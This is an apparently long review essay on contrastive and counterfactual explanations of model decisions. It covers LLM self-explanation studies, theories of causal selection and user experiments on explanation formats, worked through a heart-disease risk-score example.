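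In one of these problems, a box receives 2 pounds of jelly beans and then various other sweets, and Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. Composing a problem with a given answer is harder than solving one, so the low figures for mathematics only partly reflect how well the models can predict their own answers.

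With the plain request, validity on the mathematics problems was much higher when the original question and the request to change it were still in the conversation, in one case 86% instead of 0%, even though the revised problems were exactly the same. A user who checks an explanation by asking for the model's new answer in the same conversation may therefore get a confirmation that the model wouldn't give in a new one.

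A valid revision can still be a poor explanation if it changes too much of the text. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that valid revisions of the film reviews made after the plain request differed from the original by 42% to 80% of its length, depending on the model. Nobody can try every possible review, though, so it isn't known how much smaller the changes could have been.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this by using tables with only two to four features. The three tasks were predicting income, house prices and heart disease. For heart disease, the features were age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol. They ran each of seven language models on all 1,936 combinations of these values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its answer.

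When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were valid every time on all three tasks. On heart disease, however, o3 never found the smallest change, and its changes exceeded the smallest by an average of half the largest distance possible in the data. In 34% of heart-disease cases, it chose the highest or lowest possible values. That is like telling the 57-year-old man that his risk would be lower if he were as young as possible and had perfect readings.

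When asked for the smallest change that would alter their prediction, the models usually gave one that was too small to alter it. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. For o3 it was around 40%, and the valid answers were very close to the smallest change. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task. For a patient, a change that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it makes the explanation false. The model gives a blood pressure at which it would supposedly have predicted "no heart disease", but it still predicts heart disease at that blood pressure.

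When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording, so inconsistency wasn't the main cause. An inability to measure distance didn't explain the failures either, at least for the strongest models, since o3 always picked the closest of four given cases. They also read 30 of a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces. The traces compared distances correctly but referred to the decision as if another model had made it, and none tried to work out what the model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that models don't learn to do this because training never rewards them for predicting what they would say in another conversation.

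Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They gave ten open models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, film reviews and sentence pairs, and asked each model for minimal edits that would change its own answer. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and model family, and the largest in 87% to 94%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits usually left most of the text unchanged.

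Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to name the decisive words first and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence. They write that it also made the explanations less faithful. This is true compared with keeping the original answer in view while the model writes the edit, which succeeded in 65% of cases on average, against 63% for naming the words first. But a plain request succeeded in 62% of cases, almost the same as naming the words first.

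The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given that the tasks require different information. To turn a negative review into a positive one, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging". Anyone who reads English could predict that this would work, so the model needs no information about its own behavior. Changing that one word also changes the meaning a lot, and may go far past the point where the model's answer changes. To give the blood pressure at which it would stop predicting heart disease, the model needs to have information about its own threshold, which general medical knowledge doesn't provide. Answering a patient's question about a risk score also requires this kind of information.

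None of these studies included a model released in 2026, and newer models may do better. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on their tasks, so better results on other tests are not enough to assume that newer models do better on these.

Until someone shows otherwise, a clinic can treat the model's own answer as a suggestion and test it in a new conversation, as iFlip tests its edits. With four features, the clinic can run the model on every combination, as Mayne and colleagues did, and find the smallest change without relying on the model's own explanation. A full medical record has far too many combinations for this, so the clinic would have to use a search like those for scoring models and run the language model on each changed record.

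## How are a few causes chosen from all those that count?

A search for a contrastive explanation often finds several. The 57-year-old man is at high rather than moderate risk because of his age, his smoking, his blood pressure, or his cholesterol together with his HDL. Each explanation is correct on its own. A letter could list all four, but a model with two hundred features might yield thousands, so the clinic or its program has to choose among them.

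An event usually depends on many conditions, yet people call one of them the cause. Germund Hesslow examined this difficulty in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). Mackie (1965) gives the example of experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, and the fire could have started in other ways. Mackie still counts such a condition as a cause because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result.

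The man's smoking fits this definition. It guarantees "high" together with his age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and those three don't guarantee it without smoking. Other men reach 15 points without smoking. However, his age, blood pressure, cholesterol and HDL also fit the definition, so we can use it to identify which features count but not to choose which one to mention.

In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward recalls that David Lewis called selecting some causes over others "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about its principles. According to Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, most writers since John Stuart Mill have believed that only a pragmatic answer is possible, one that depends on the purposes of the people talking. She instead proposes a principled answer based on a trade-off between abstraction and stability.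 *Causal selection in context* (2025) points out that philosophers still disagree about whether a pragmatic choice has to be arbitrary.

Hesslow argued that people don't select causes arbitrarily, because different people select them in similar ways. Woodward reaches the same conclusion from recent experiments. He finds regular patterns that often serve a purpose, such as identifying the best place to intervene, though he adds that people sometimes select causes in ways that don't serve their goals.

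### The contrast comes first

In Hesslow's account, we explain why an object differs from a reference class, a set of comparison objects that lack the property being explained. Any factor that the object shares with the reference class is ruled out as an explanation, much as under Lipton's difference condition. If only one difference remains, no further selection is needed.

Chin-Parker and Cantelon observed this filter in an experiment with pictures of robots. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Participants who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained the category concentrated on features that distinguished it from another.

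The filter removes fewer causes when the foil is a category rather than a person. The question "Why high rather than moderate?" still leaves the man's four answers, so choosing among them requires a further criterion.

### What people prefer

Psychologists have found several criteria people use to choose among causes, mostly in experiments about accidents and illnesses collected in Miller's review. The best known is abnormality. Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who died in a car crash on his way home, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "If only". Participants more often wished he had taken his usual route if the story mentioned an unusual one, and more often wished he had left at his usual time if it mentioned that he had left early.

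Quillien and Lucas (2023) ask why people blame a forest fire on the lightning and not on the oxygen or the dry weather. They suggest that people judge causes by imagining other ways things could have gone. Earlier experiments fit this theory, but Quillien and Lucas concede that those experiments don't distinguish it well from some rival theories.

People don't always favour the abnormal event as the cause. Woodward describes experiments by Icard and colleagues with stories like this one: staff may take pens from a secretary's desk and professors may not, but a staff member and a professor each take one, and the secretary then can't take down an important message. Participants rated the professor's action as more of a cause. But when either of two events would have been enough for the outcome, they favoured the more normal one.

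Necessity and sufficiency together can explain both results. If an effect needs both causes, they are equally necessary, but the rare one comes closer to being sufficient because the common one is usually present already. If either cause is enough on its own, both are sufficient, but the common one comes closer to being necessary because the effect would seldom occur without it.

This exception could mislead a patient. Suppose another man of 57 smokes and has diabetes, with a cholesterol of 210, an HDL of 47 and an untreated blood pressure of 125. He has 19 points. He would have 15 if he didn't smoke and 16 if he didn't have diabetes, so he would still be "high" either way. People would usually cite whichever of the two is more common, but changing that one alone wouldn't change his category. A contrastive explanation based on these two features has to include both. A program should therefore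 apply the contrast before any human preference.

Necessity also comes in degrees. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams play a game in which each member counted triangles and the team won or lost based on the combined accuracy of the counts. A version of the formula predicted the responsibility participants assigned to each player better than two simpler models did. For the first man, age, smoking and blood pressure each have a responsibility of 1. Cholesterol and HDL each have ½, because neither changes his category unless another factor changes too.

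A robust cause is one that would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different. We can measure robustness on the points table by fixing one of the man's values and trying every combination of ranges for the others, assuming no blood-pressure medicine. With his age fixed, 68% of the combinations are "high", compared with 65% for smoking, 60% for blood pressure, and 53% for cholesterol and HDL together. Age is the most robust cause by this measure, slightly ahead of smoking.

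Whether an event was controllable often matters more to people than whether it was abnormal. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. He is late because he stopped at a bar and because of three events outside his control, such as unusual traffic. When asked to undo one event, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

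People also like simple explanations. When Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation to a combination of three separate causes. Lombrozo later showed that many people choose the single cause even when they have figures indicating that the combination is more likely. This preference is a danger in diagnosis but less of a problem in explaining a score, since all four of the man's answers certainly count in the table.

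Finally, people leave out what the listener already knows. In a study by Kashima and colleagues, participants explaining an action didn't mention the person's beliefs if the listener could see what those beliefs were. *Causal explanation and explanatory selection* (Schweder, 1999) builds this into the theory of selection by having the reference class reflect the beliefs of both the person asking and the person explaining. A doctor and a patient may therefore need different explanations of the same score.

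Here is what each criterion selects for the first man, assuming that most patients of his age don't smoke and that he has only just learned his readings:

| Criterion | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | Smoking | Most men of his age at the clinic don't smoke |
| Necessity | Age, smoking or blood pressure | Changing any one of them can be enough |
| Sufficiency and robustness | Age | It comes closest to guaranteeing "high" |
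| Controllability | Smoking | He can stop, but he can't get younger |
| Simplicity | Age, smoking or blood pressure | Each is a single feature |
| Listener's knowledge | Blood pressure | He already knows his age and that he smokes |

Blood pressure also seems controllable, but lowering it with medicine would still leave him at "high" risk. A reading below 120 is worth 0 points with medicine, instead of −2 without it, so he would have 16 points. Cholesterol with HDL isn't the best choice on any criterion, though a patient who has come to ask about his diet may want to hear about it.

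### How programs select

Programs mostly use simpler rules. The easiest is to keep the largest attributions, as LIME does when its user limits the number of features. For the man of 57, a limit of two leaves age and smoking, but those add up to only 14 points, which is "moderate". He crossed the threshold only because of the small contributions that the program dropped. The result also depends on the baseline, as the attributions do.

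A program can instead penalise the number of features changed. When the program couldn't change the man's age or smoking, changing three readings gave a distance of 2.00, and changing blood pressure alone gave 2.17. If the designer adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each changed feature, the totals become $2.00 + 3\lambda$ and $2.17 + \lambda$, so changing blood pressure alone has the lower total when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.085. The penalty favours simpler explanations, as people do, but the program must still use distance to choose between two explanations with one feature each, and distance has little to do with what a patient finds informative.

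Returning a sufficient set is the most cautious rule, but it hardly shortens this man's answer, since both of his sets have four features.

The last approach is to give several different answers and let the person choose. After finding one contrastive set, the program excludes it and searches again. The man would get all four and learn something new from each. In a larger model, many sets would be near copies of each other, so the designer would still need a rule for choosing which ones to show, such as preferring sets that overlap as little as possible.

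### Selection by human input

None of these rules uses information about the person who will read the explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding it by asking people to mark which features they consider important in a small sample of cases. A second, simpler model learns from their marks to predict which features they would pick in new cases, and the program emphasises those in its explanations. What people are asked to mark depends on the purpose. A loan officer could mark what is relevant to credit risk, a developer what looks abnormal, and a rejected applicant what he can change.

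Lai and colleagues tested only relevance, using film reviews. A model judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that counted most. The selective version turned words grey if a second model predicted that people would find them irrelevant. Participants then gave their own judgement of 20 reviews. The model was right about 85% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This let them measure over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted.

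In the first study, with 118 participants, one group saw ordinary explanations and two groups saw explanations selected from their own input. Selection had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance. Participants in the two selective groups found the AI more useful and felt that they understood it better, but they found the task more demanding. Participants who gave input by criticising the model's highlighted words approved 52 different words on average, while those who had to think of words themselves named only 11. None of the ten words they named most often indicated a negative review, and the second model then greyed out useful words such as "best".

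The second study had 161 participants, who gave no input. The program instead used the majority opinion of the people who had criticised the highlights in the first study. When each participant saw a random sample of reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. When everyone saw the same 20 reviews as in the first study, selection again had no significant effect, and accuracy was if anything slightly lower. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sample, in which participants' mistakes clustered on two reviews. That is plausible, but the improvement comes from comparing two groups of about 40 people, so it needs to be replicated before it can be relied on.

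The source of the improvement is also uncertain, because the grey words showed participants what other people thought of the review. When the model was wrong, selection raised the proportion of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. Almost anyone can tell that "this" is irrelevant to the quality of a film, but few patients know how much an HDL of 47 should count towards a risk score, so a panel of patients could not select causes this way. Lai and colleagues suggest asking experts in such cases.

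The most consistent result, across both studies and both samples, was that participants rated their own understanding of the model higher. But an explanation that plays down the model's odd reasons will seem more sensible whether or not readers can predict what the model will do next.

### Choosing features that people understand

*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) moves the selection to an earlier stage by choosing which features the model can use. People first rated how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and one for predicting from medical readings whether someone smokes. For each data set, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable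 of the eight or nine most informative. On the medical data, the second model used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 75% on both data sets (averaged over the two outcomes). Rossberg and colleagues conclude that making a model understandable reduces its accuracy very little. However, both models had only five features. On the medical data, a model with all 24 features reached 83%, so using only five features reduced accuracy much more than the choice of which five did.

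When 59 people rated explanations from both models on a scale from 10 to 50, those with the understandable features scored only 1.0 and 0.1 points higher, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and picked the one they understood better. They chose the understandable features in an estimated 65% of cases for the telephone data and 72% for the medical data. People seem to notice the difference mainly when they see both versions side by side, but patients see only one. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the explanations correctly.

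Selecting features before training has the advantage that a short explanation can be complete. If a model is trained on only five features, a list of those five includes every feature it uses.

### Leaving out the awkward cause

Selecting afterwards has no such safeguard. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and either a higher income or a different postcode would have changed the decision. In a segregated city, postcode largely reveals ethnicity, which the law forbids the bank to base its decision on. The bank writes, "We would have approved your application if your income had been higher." The letter is true and short, and it names something the applicant may be able to change, but it gives him no reason to suspect that his address also counted.

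This can happen without the bank intending it. People prefer causes that they can control, and a designer who follows that preference will tell the program to hold fixed whatever an applicant can't change, including age, sex and ethnicity. Wachter and colleagues' search exposed their network's reliance on race, but would have missed that reliance if they had restricted the search to changeable features.

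Lai and colleagues recognise a basic tension between selecting reasons and being faithful to the model. They say that selection should help people cope with too much information, not deceive them, and that people should keep control over what they see. They leave open how to choose a panel that represents the users, when a panel provides the input, and how to keep developers from deliberately misrepresenting those users.

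One remedy is to fix the selection rule before any case comes up. A clinic could commit to giving the contrastive set with the fewest features and, if several tie, the one whose features have the most points. The 57-year-old man would then be told about his age, even if his doctor would rather talk about smoking. This prevents the clinic from choosing a convenient reason for each patient, which matters even more where the law limits the number of reasons. But a bank can still choose a rule because it tends to keep a particular feature out of the letters. An auditor with access to the model can check for this by comparing how often postcode belongs to a contrastive set with how often the letters mention it. A large gap would show that the rule hides postcode, even though every letter is true.

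Another remedy is to send the short explanation and provide the full list on request. This fits the view of Mittelstadt and colleagues, who want explanations to be interactive so that people can question and contest a decision. A selected explanation is incomplete by design, and there is some evidence that people want the rest. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Users liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them.

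The full list only helps people who ask for it, and it may leave out some causes. The man's list of points has six rows, but his sex is not among them because the clinic accounted for it by using the table for men. On the women's table, the same age, habits and readings come to 16 points, a risk of about 16%, which is "moderate". "Because you are a man" is therefore another correct answer to his question.

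## Do people understand or decide better with one format than with another?

Some formats help with some tasks, but the gains are small, and no format has helped with everything researchers have measured. "Better" can mean four things. Suppose a doctor uses software that applies the Framingham table and explains each result. She may like the explanations. She may learn to predict which category the software will give the next patient. She may make better decisions while using it, for instance about whom to treat. And she may learn to make better decisions without it.

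Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee good decisions, or vice versa. A doctor who copies every category the software shows her decides exactly as well as the software, but she may be unable to predict any of its results. If she learns to predict them, she may still repeat the software's mistakes.

Delaney and colleagues found that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactual explanations included any evaluation with users, a count cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026).

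### The first comparisons

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people how just they found automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The format of the explanation affected their answers mainly when they saw several formats. When they saw only one, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the format. Real applicants also see only one format, since a bank sends them one letter.

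In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), Van der Waa and three colleagues gave participants computer advice on managing diabetes, accompanied by a contrastive rule, a contrasting example or no explanation. The rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. Neither format improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

Two further studies compared counterfactual explanations ("if you had drunk less, you would have been under the limit") with causal ones ("because you drank this much, you were over the limit"). In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of a simple program. Those who read counterfactuals predicted better than those who got no explanation, but no better than those who read causal explanations. Participants still found counterfactuals more satisfying and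 trusted them more. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (2023), Celar and Byrne again found that people judged counterfactuals more helpful, although the two formats improved predictions equally. Counterfactuals did improve participants' own decisions more than causal explanations did.

Röber and colleagues cite Warren's experiment both as a study in which counterfactuals helped and as one in which they didn't. Both citations can be right, because the result depends on whether one compares counterfactuals with no explanation or with another format. The newer experiments are ambiguous in the same way.

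### What people like

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in an automated home and office. In one scene, a speaker was on. The causal explanation was that nobody was holding a meeting and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting. For each scene, participants ranked the two explanations and the option of no explanation.

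Participants did not clearly prefer either format overall. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often. They preferred the causal explanation when the scene involved time pressure, and the counterfactual when they wanted to change something and the explanation offered a way to do it. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94), while the two formats scored about the same for content (3.53 and 3.65). A program filled in the counterfactuals from a template, so a better template might remove much of the disadvantage. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and with only six scenes it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from other differences between them.

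If the pattern carries over to risk scores, a nurse in a hurry would want "high, because he smokes", while a patient with time to think would want "moderate, if you didn't smoke", although the two explanations contain almost the same information.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares contrastive explanations with complete ones. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program whose designer has written out its goals, the ways of achieving them and the conditions for each. Nothing about it is learned, so a complete explanation is available for comparison. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card. The complete explanation has six parts, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop. The explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has only two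 parts, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the complete one had passed ten parts.

Winikoff then ran a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed the answers of 104 people. One group read complete explanations, another read contrastive ones, and the third read none. Everyone then saw both formats for all six situations and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the complete one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the complete explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation used throwing the pancake as the foil, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip.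 It would not have answered the question of someone who had never thought of throwing the pancake.

Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read complete ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But they did not trust them significantly more than participants who read no explanation. In two situations, people who read complete explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. So the contrastive format may have avoided harm from long explanations without improving on no explanation. These results are all self-reports. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate here, but the study doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation would raise trust in a system that had chosen badly.

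### Explanations with nothing in them

Liking would be a useful measure if people liked good explanations more than bad ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with explanations that told people nothing new. They call these explanations placebic, after experiments by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found that people would often accept an empty reason for a small request. For the man of 57, a placebic explanation would be "Your risk is high because your points are in the high range."

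The 189 participants had to choose the age at which people should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension, to get the largest total payout. Each case listed marital status, current age, lifespan and the size of the basic benefit. Participants first practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. One third also got useful explanations written by the researchers, one third got placebic ones, and the rest got none. All participants then did ten new cases without help, for a bonus that shrank with every year of error.

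Participants rated the useful and the placebic explanations as equally satisfying, but those who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test than those who had read placebic ones. They also earned larger bonuses than both other groups. Their errors, measured in years, were smaller than those of the group without explanations, but this difference was less certain (p = 0.07). Placebic explanations brought no improvement over no explanations.

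This experiment limits what we can conclude from studies that compared contrastive explanations with other formats, though it made no such comparison itself. If people feel as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one, higher satisfaction with one format is weak evidence that it is more informative. People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar problem. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after being tested on it. Participants in Lai and colleagues' experiments on selected explanations also felt that they understood the model better, whether or not they judged the reviews more accurately.

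### Computed measures of quality

Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so developers often score counterfactual explanations with formulas. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such formulas with people's ratings.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
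| Closeness | How far the changed input is from the five most similar real cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to each other |
| Oracle score | How strongly both the model and a second model assign the changed input to the foil |
| Trust score | How much nearer the changed input is to real cases of the foil than to those of any other class |
| Completeness | How much of the five largest feature attributions belongs to the features that change |

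The man of 57 could be told that he would be at moderate risk if he didn't smoke. This explanation has a sparsity of 1, the best possible. Its completeness is only 22% against a baseline of zero points on every item, because smoking supplies 4 of his 18 points. "If you were under 50" has the same sparsity and a completeness of 56%. The formulas don't measure which explanation he would prefer to hear.

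The researchers generated explanations for three models, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by obesity level, and patients by whether they had heart disease. Their program found a valid counterfactual for only 25 of the 60 heart patients it tried. In all, 167 people rated 85 explanations for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

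The measures correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied across data sets. Combining several measures didn't reliably predict the ratings any better. This weakens the case for methods that optimise such measures by searching for the smallest change (proximity) or the fewest features (sparsity).

The study doesn't show that the formulas are worthless. With 25 or 30 explanations for each data set, it could reliably detect only a strong correlation, of 0.5 or more, so it could have missed a moderate one. The ratings also left little for the formulas to predict. The average ratings of the 85 explanations had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, and individual raters often disagreed with each other. The explanations may have seemed so alike because one method generated them all.

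The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, which Liedeker and colleagues take as a sign that they capture one underlying notion of quality. But people may have formed a general impression and based all five ratings on it. If Shymanski's participants are typical, even a formula that predicted satisfaction perfectly would not identify the explanations that help people. To find those, researchers would have to compare the formulas with how well people perform after reading the explanations.

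### Estimating house prices

Röber and colleagues measured performance by having 236 people, recruited online, estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model. The houses were synthetic but based on the real market. The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It used ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The researchers deliberately made the model decent but not excellent, so that people would have some reason not to rely on it every time.

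Each participant was assigned at random to one of four conditions:

- no explanation, only the model's prediction when the task included one
- a feature attribution computed with SHAP
- a point counterfactual, which gives a single changed value for each feature
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature

For the man of 57, "if your blood pressure had been 119" is a point counterfactual, and "if your blood pressure had been below 120" is an interval. From the interval, he can tell that any value below 120 would have had the same effect. In the house-price task, the foil was always a price €50,000 lower. None of the participants had asked why a house wasn't €50,000 cheaper, but they still learned something from the answer about how sensitive the model was to each feature.

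In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and their explanation, and estimated each house's true price. They learned the true price after each estimate. The next table shows how much each format changed the size of their errors compared with no explanation, adjusted for age, gender and education. The unit is roughly one standard deviation of the errors, and a negative number means better estimates.

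| Format | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the intervals did significantly better than no explanation, but Röber and colleagues report in their discussion that the differences between the formats were not significant. Intervals beat point counterfactuals by only 0.041, a quarter of their advantage over no explanation. The data therefore don't support the clear "superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types" that the researchers describe in their summary. One format's p-value can fall just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 and another's just above it even if the formats don't really differ. All three formats may have helped a little, and the evidence is strongest for intervals.

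The first part measured how well people decided with help, because participants could see the model's prediction while they made their estimates. Röber and colleagues also treat the errors in these estimates as a measure of how well people understood the model, but someone who understood nothing would have done fairly well by copying the prediction.

The second part came closer to measuring understanding. Participants estimated the true price of 20 new houses and what the model would predict for each. Only afterwards did they see both figures and the explanation, so they could keep learning. No format made a significant difference to either estimate. The group without explanations could also learn, because it saw the model's prediction for every house. Forty examples may also be too few to learn how a random forest with ten features behaves, whatever the explanation format.

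This result bears on the claim that a patient "understands the model" after reading why his score was high. A patient gets one explanation, while these participants got up to 40 and still couldn't predict the model better than people given none.

### More reliance and justified reliance

In the last part of the same experiment, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. They lost points for errors, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the attribution and point counterfactual groups did not. For half of the houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features. On those houses the difference disappeared, and all the groups chose the model more than half the time.

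Röber and colleagues interpret the greater reliance as trust that people demonstrate rather than merely report, which is an improvement on a questionnaire. But trust is only useful if it is justified. To test this, an experiment has to compare how often people follow the model when it is good and when it is bad. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that their design can't settle whether the extra reliance was warranted. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it more was probably a good choice on average. Nobody knows whether the intervals helped them recognise the houses for which relying on the model was a bad choice.

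Clinics that use risk scores most need doctors to notice when a score misses something important. The Framingham table, for example, omits family history. If a patient's father and brother both had heart attacks in their forties, the doctor should hesitate to accept a reassuring score. An explanation that makes her accept scores more often could make her less likely to notice that this patient's score may be too low.

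Men made larger errors than women and chose the model less often, a result the researchers hadn't planned to look for. None of the other characteristics they recorded, such as education or experience with AI, accounted for the difference.

### Learning to decide without help

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far that contrastive explanations can do something that ordinary ones don't. Buçinca and colleagues were worried about deskilling, where people who get recommendations from a computer may stop developing their own judgement. They suspected that ordinary explanations don't prevent this because such explanations justify the computer's choice without addressing what the person was thinking.

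The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for an imaginary person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The computer suggests Pilates. The ordinary, or "unilateral", explanation lists the reasons for Pilates: the intensity suits her fitness, it builds strength and flexibility, and people do it indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for her flexibility. It doesn't mention the indoor setting, because that is no reason to prefer Pilates to resistance training.

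The unilateral explanations in the experiment were readable lists of written reasons, not numbers, so comparing them with contrastive explanations provides no direct evidence about SHAP values.

#### Predicting the foil

To write such an explanation, the program needs a foil before the person has said anything. Buçinca and colleagues predicted it from other people's answers:

1. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, ranked exercises for a series of imaginary people. From these rankings, the researchers learned how much weight she gave to intensity, to each goal and to each preference. The weights produce a score for every exercise.
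2. They asked online workers to choose exercises for 30 imaginary people without help. From those answers they learned a second set of weights, which describes how untrained people choose on average.
3. For each new case, the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights is the correct suggestion. The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the untrained people's weights, leaving out the one that the computer suggests.
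4. The program compares the two exercises on each consideration $c$, using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta_c = w_c\, g_c(x, P) - w_c\, g_c(x, Q)$$

Here $x$ is the person, $P$ the suggested exercise and $Q$ the foil. The function $g_c$ measures how well an exercise fits the person on consideration $c$, and $w_c$ is the expert's weight for that consideration. The same subtraction was used to explain why a picture was a beagle rather than a foxhound. If $\Delta_c$ is positive, the explanation includes the consideration as a reason for $P$; if it is negative, as a point in favor of $Q$; and if it is zero, the explanation omits it. The language model GPT-4 then turned the result into sentences.

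A more common default is to use the model's own second choice as the foil. In a check on 1,000 imaginary people, that choice matched the exercise a human would most likely pick, as predicted from human answers, only 63% of the time.

The prediction was still crude. It used one set of weights for everybody, although the workers' answers varied widely. For 50 new imaginary people, the untrained workers' weights picked the same exercise as the expert's weights 60% of the time. In those cases, the program had to use the second choice from the workers' weights as the foil. Many workers could still have given that answer, since individual workers were right only about 30% of the time.

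#### Five conditions

The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after removing those who seemed inattentive. Everyone did five cases without help, then 14 in one of the five conditions below, and then five more without help to measure what they had learned.

| Condition | Correct during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Suggestion with unilateral explanation | 58% | 39% |
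| Suggestion with contrastive explanation, random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Own choice first, then contrastive explanation with that choice as the foil | 57% | 43% |
| Suggestion with contrastive explanation, predicted foil | 56% | 47% |

The percentages are adjusted for how well people did on the first five cases. During the 14 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between contrastive and unilateral explanations, whether the foil was the predicted one or the participant's own choice.

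Afterwards, those who had seen predicted foils did best, beating the unilateral group by 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The next table gives each difference in learning as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | *d* | 95% interval | Significant after correction? |
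|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil against no AI | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.94 | yes |
| Own choice as foil against no AI | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.74 | yes |
| Random foil against no AI | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.67 | yes |
| Unilateral against no AI | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.57 | no |
| Predicted foil against unilateral | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.60 | yes |
| Own choice as foil against unilateral | 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.40 | no |
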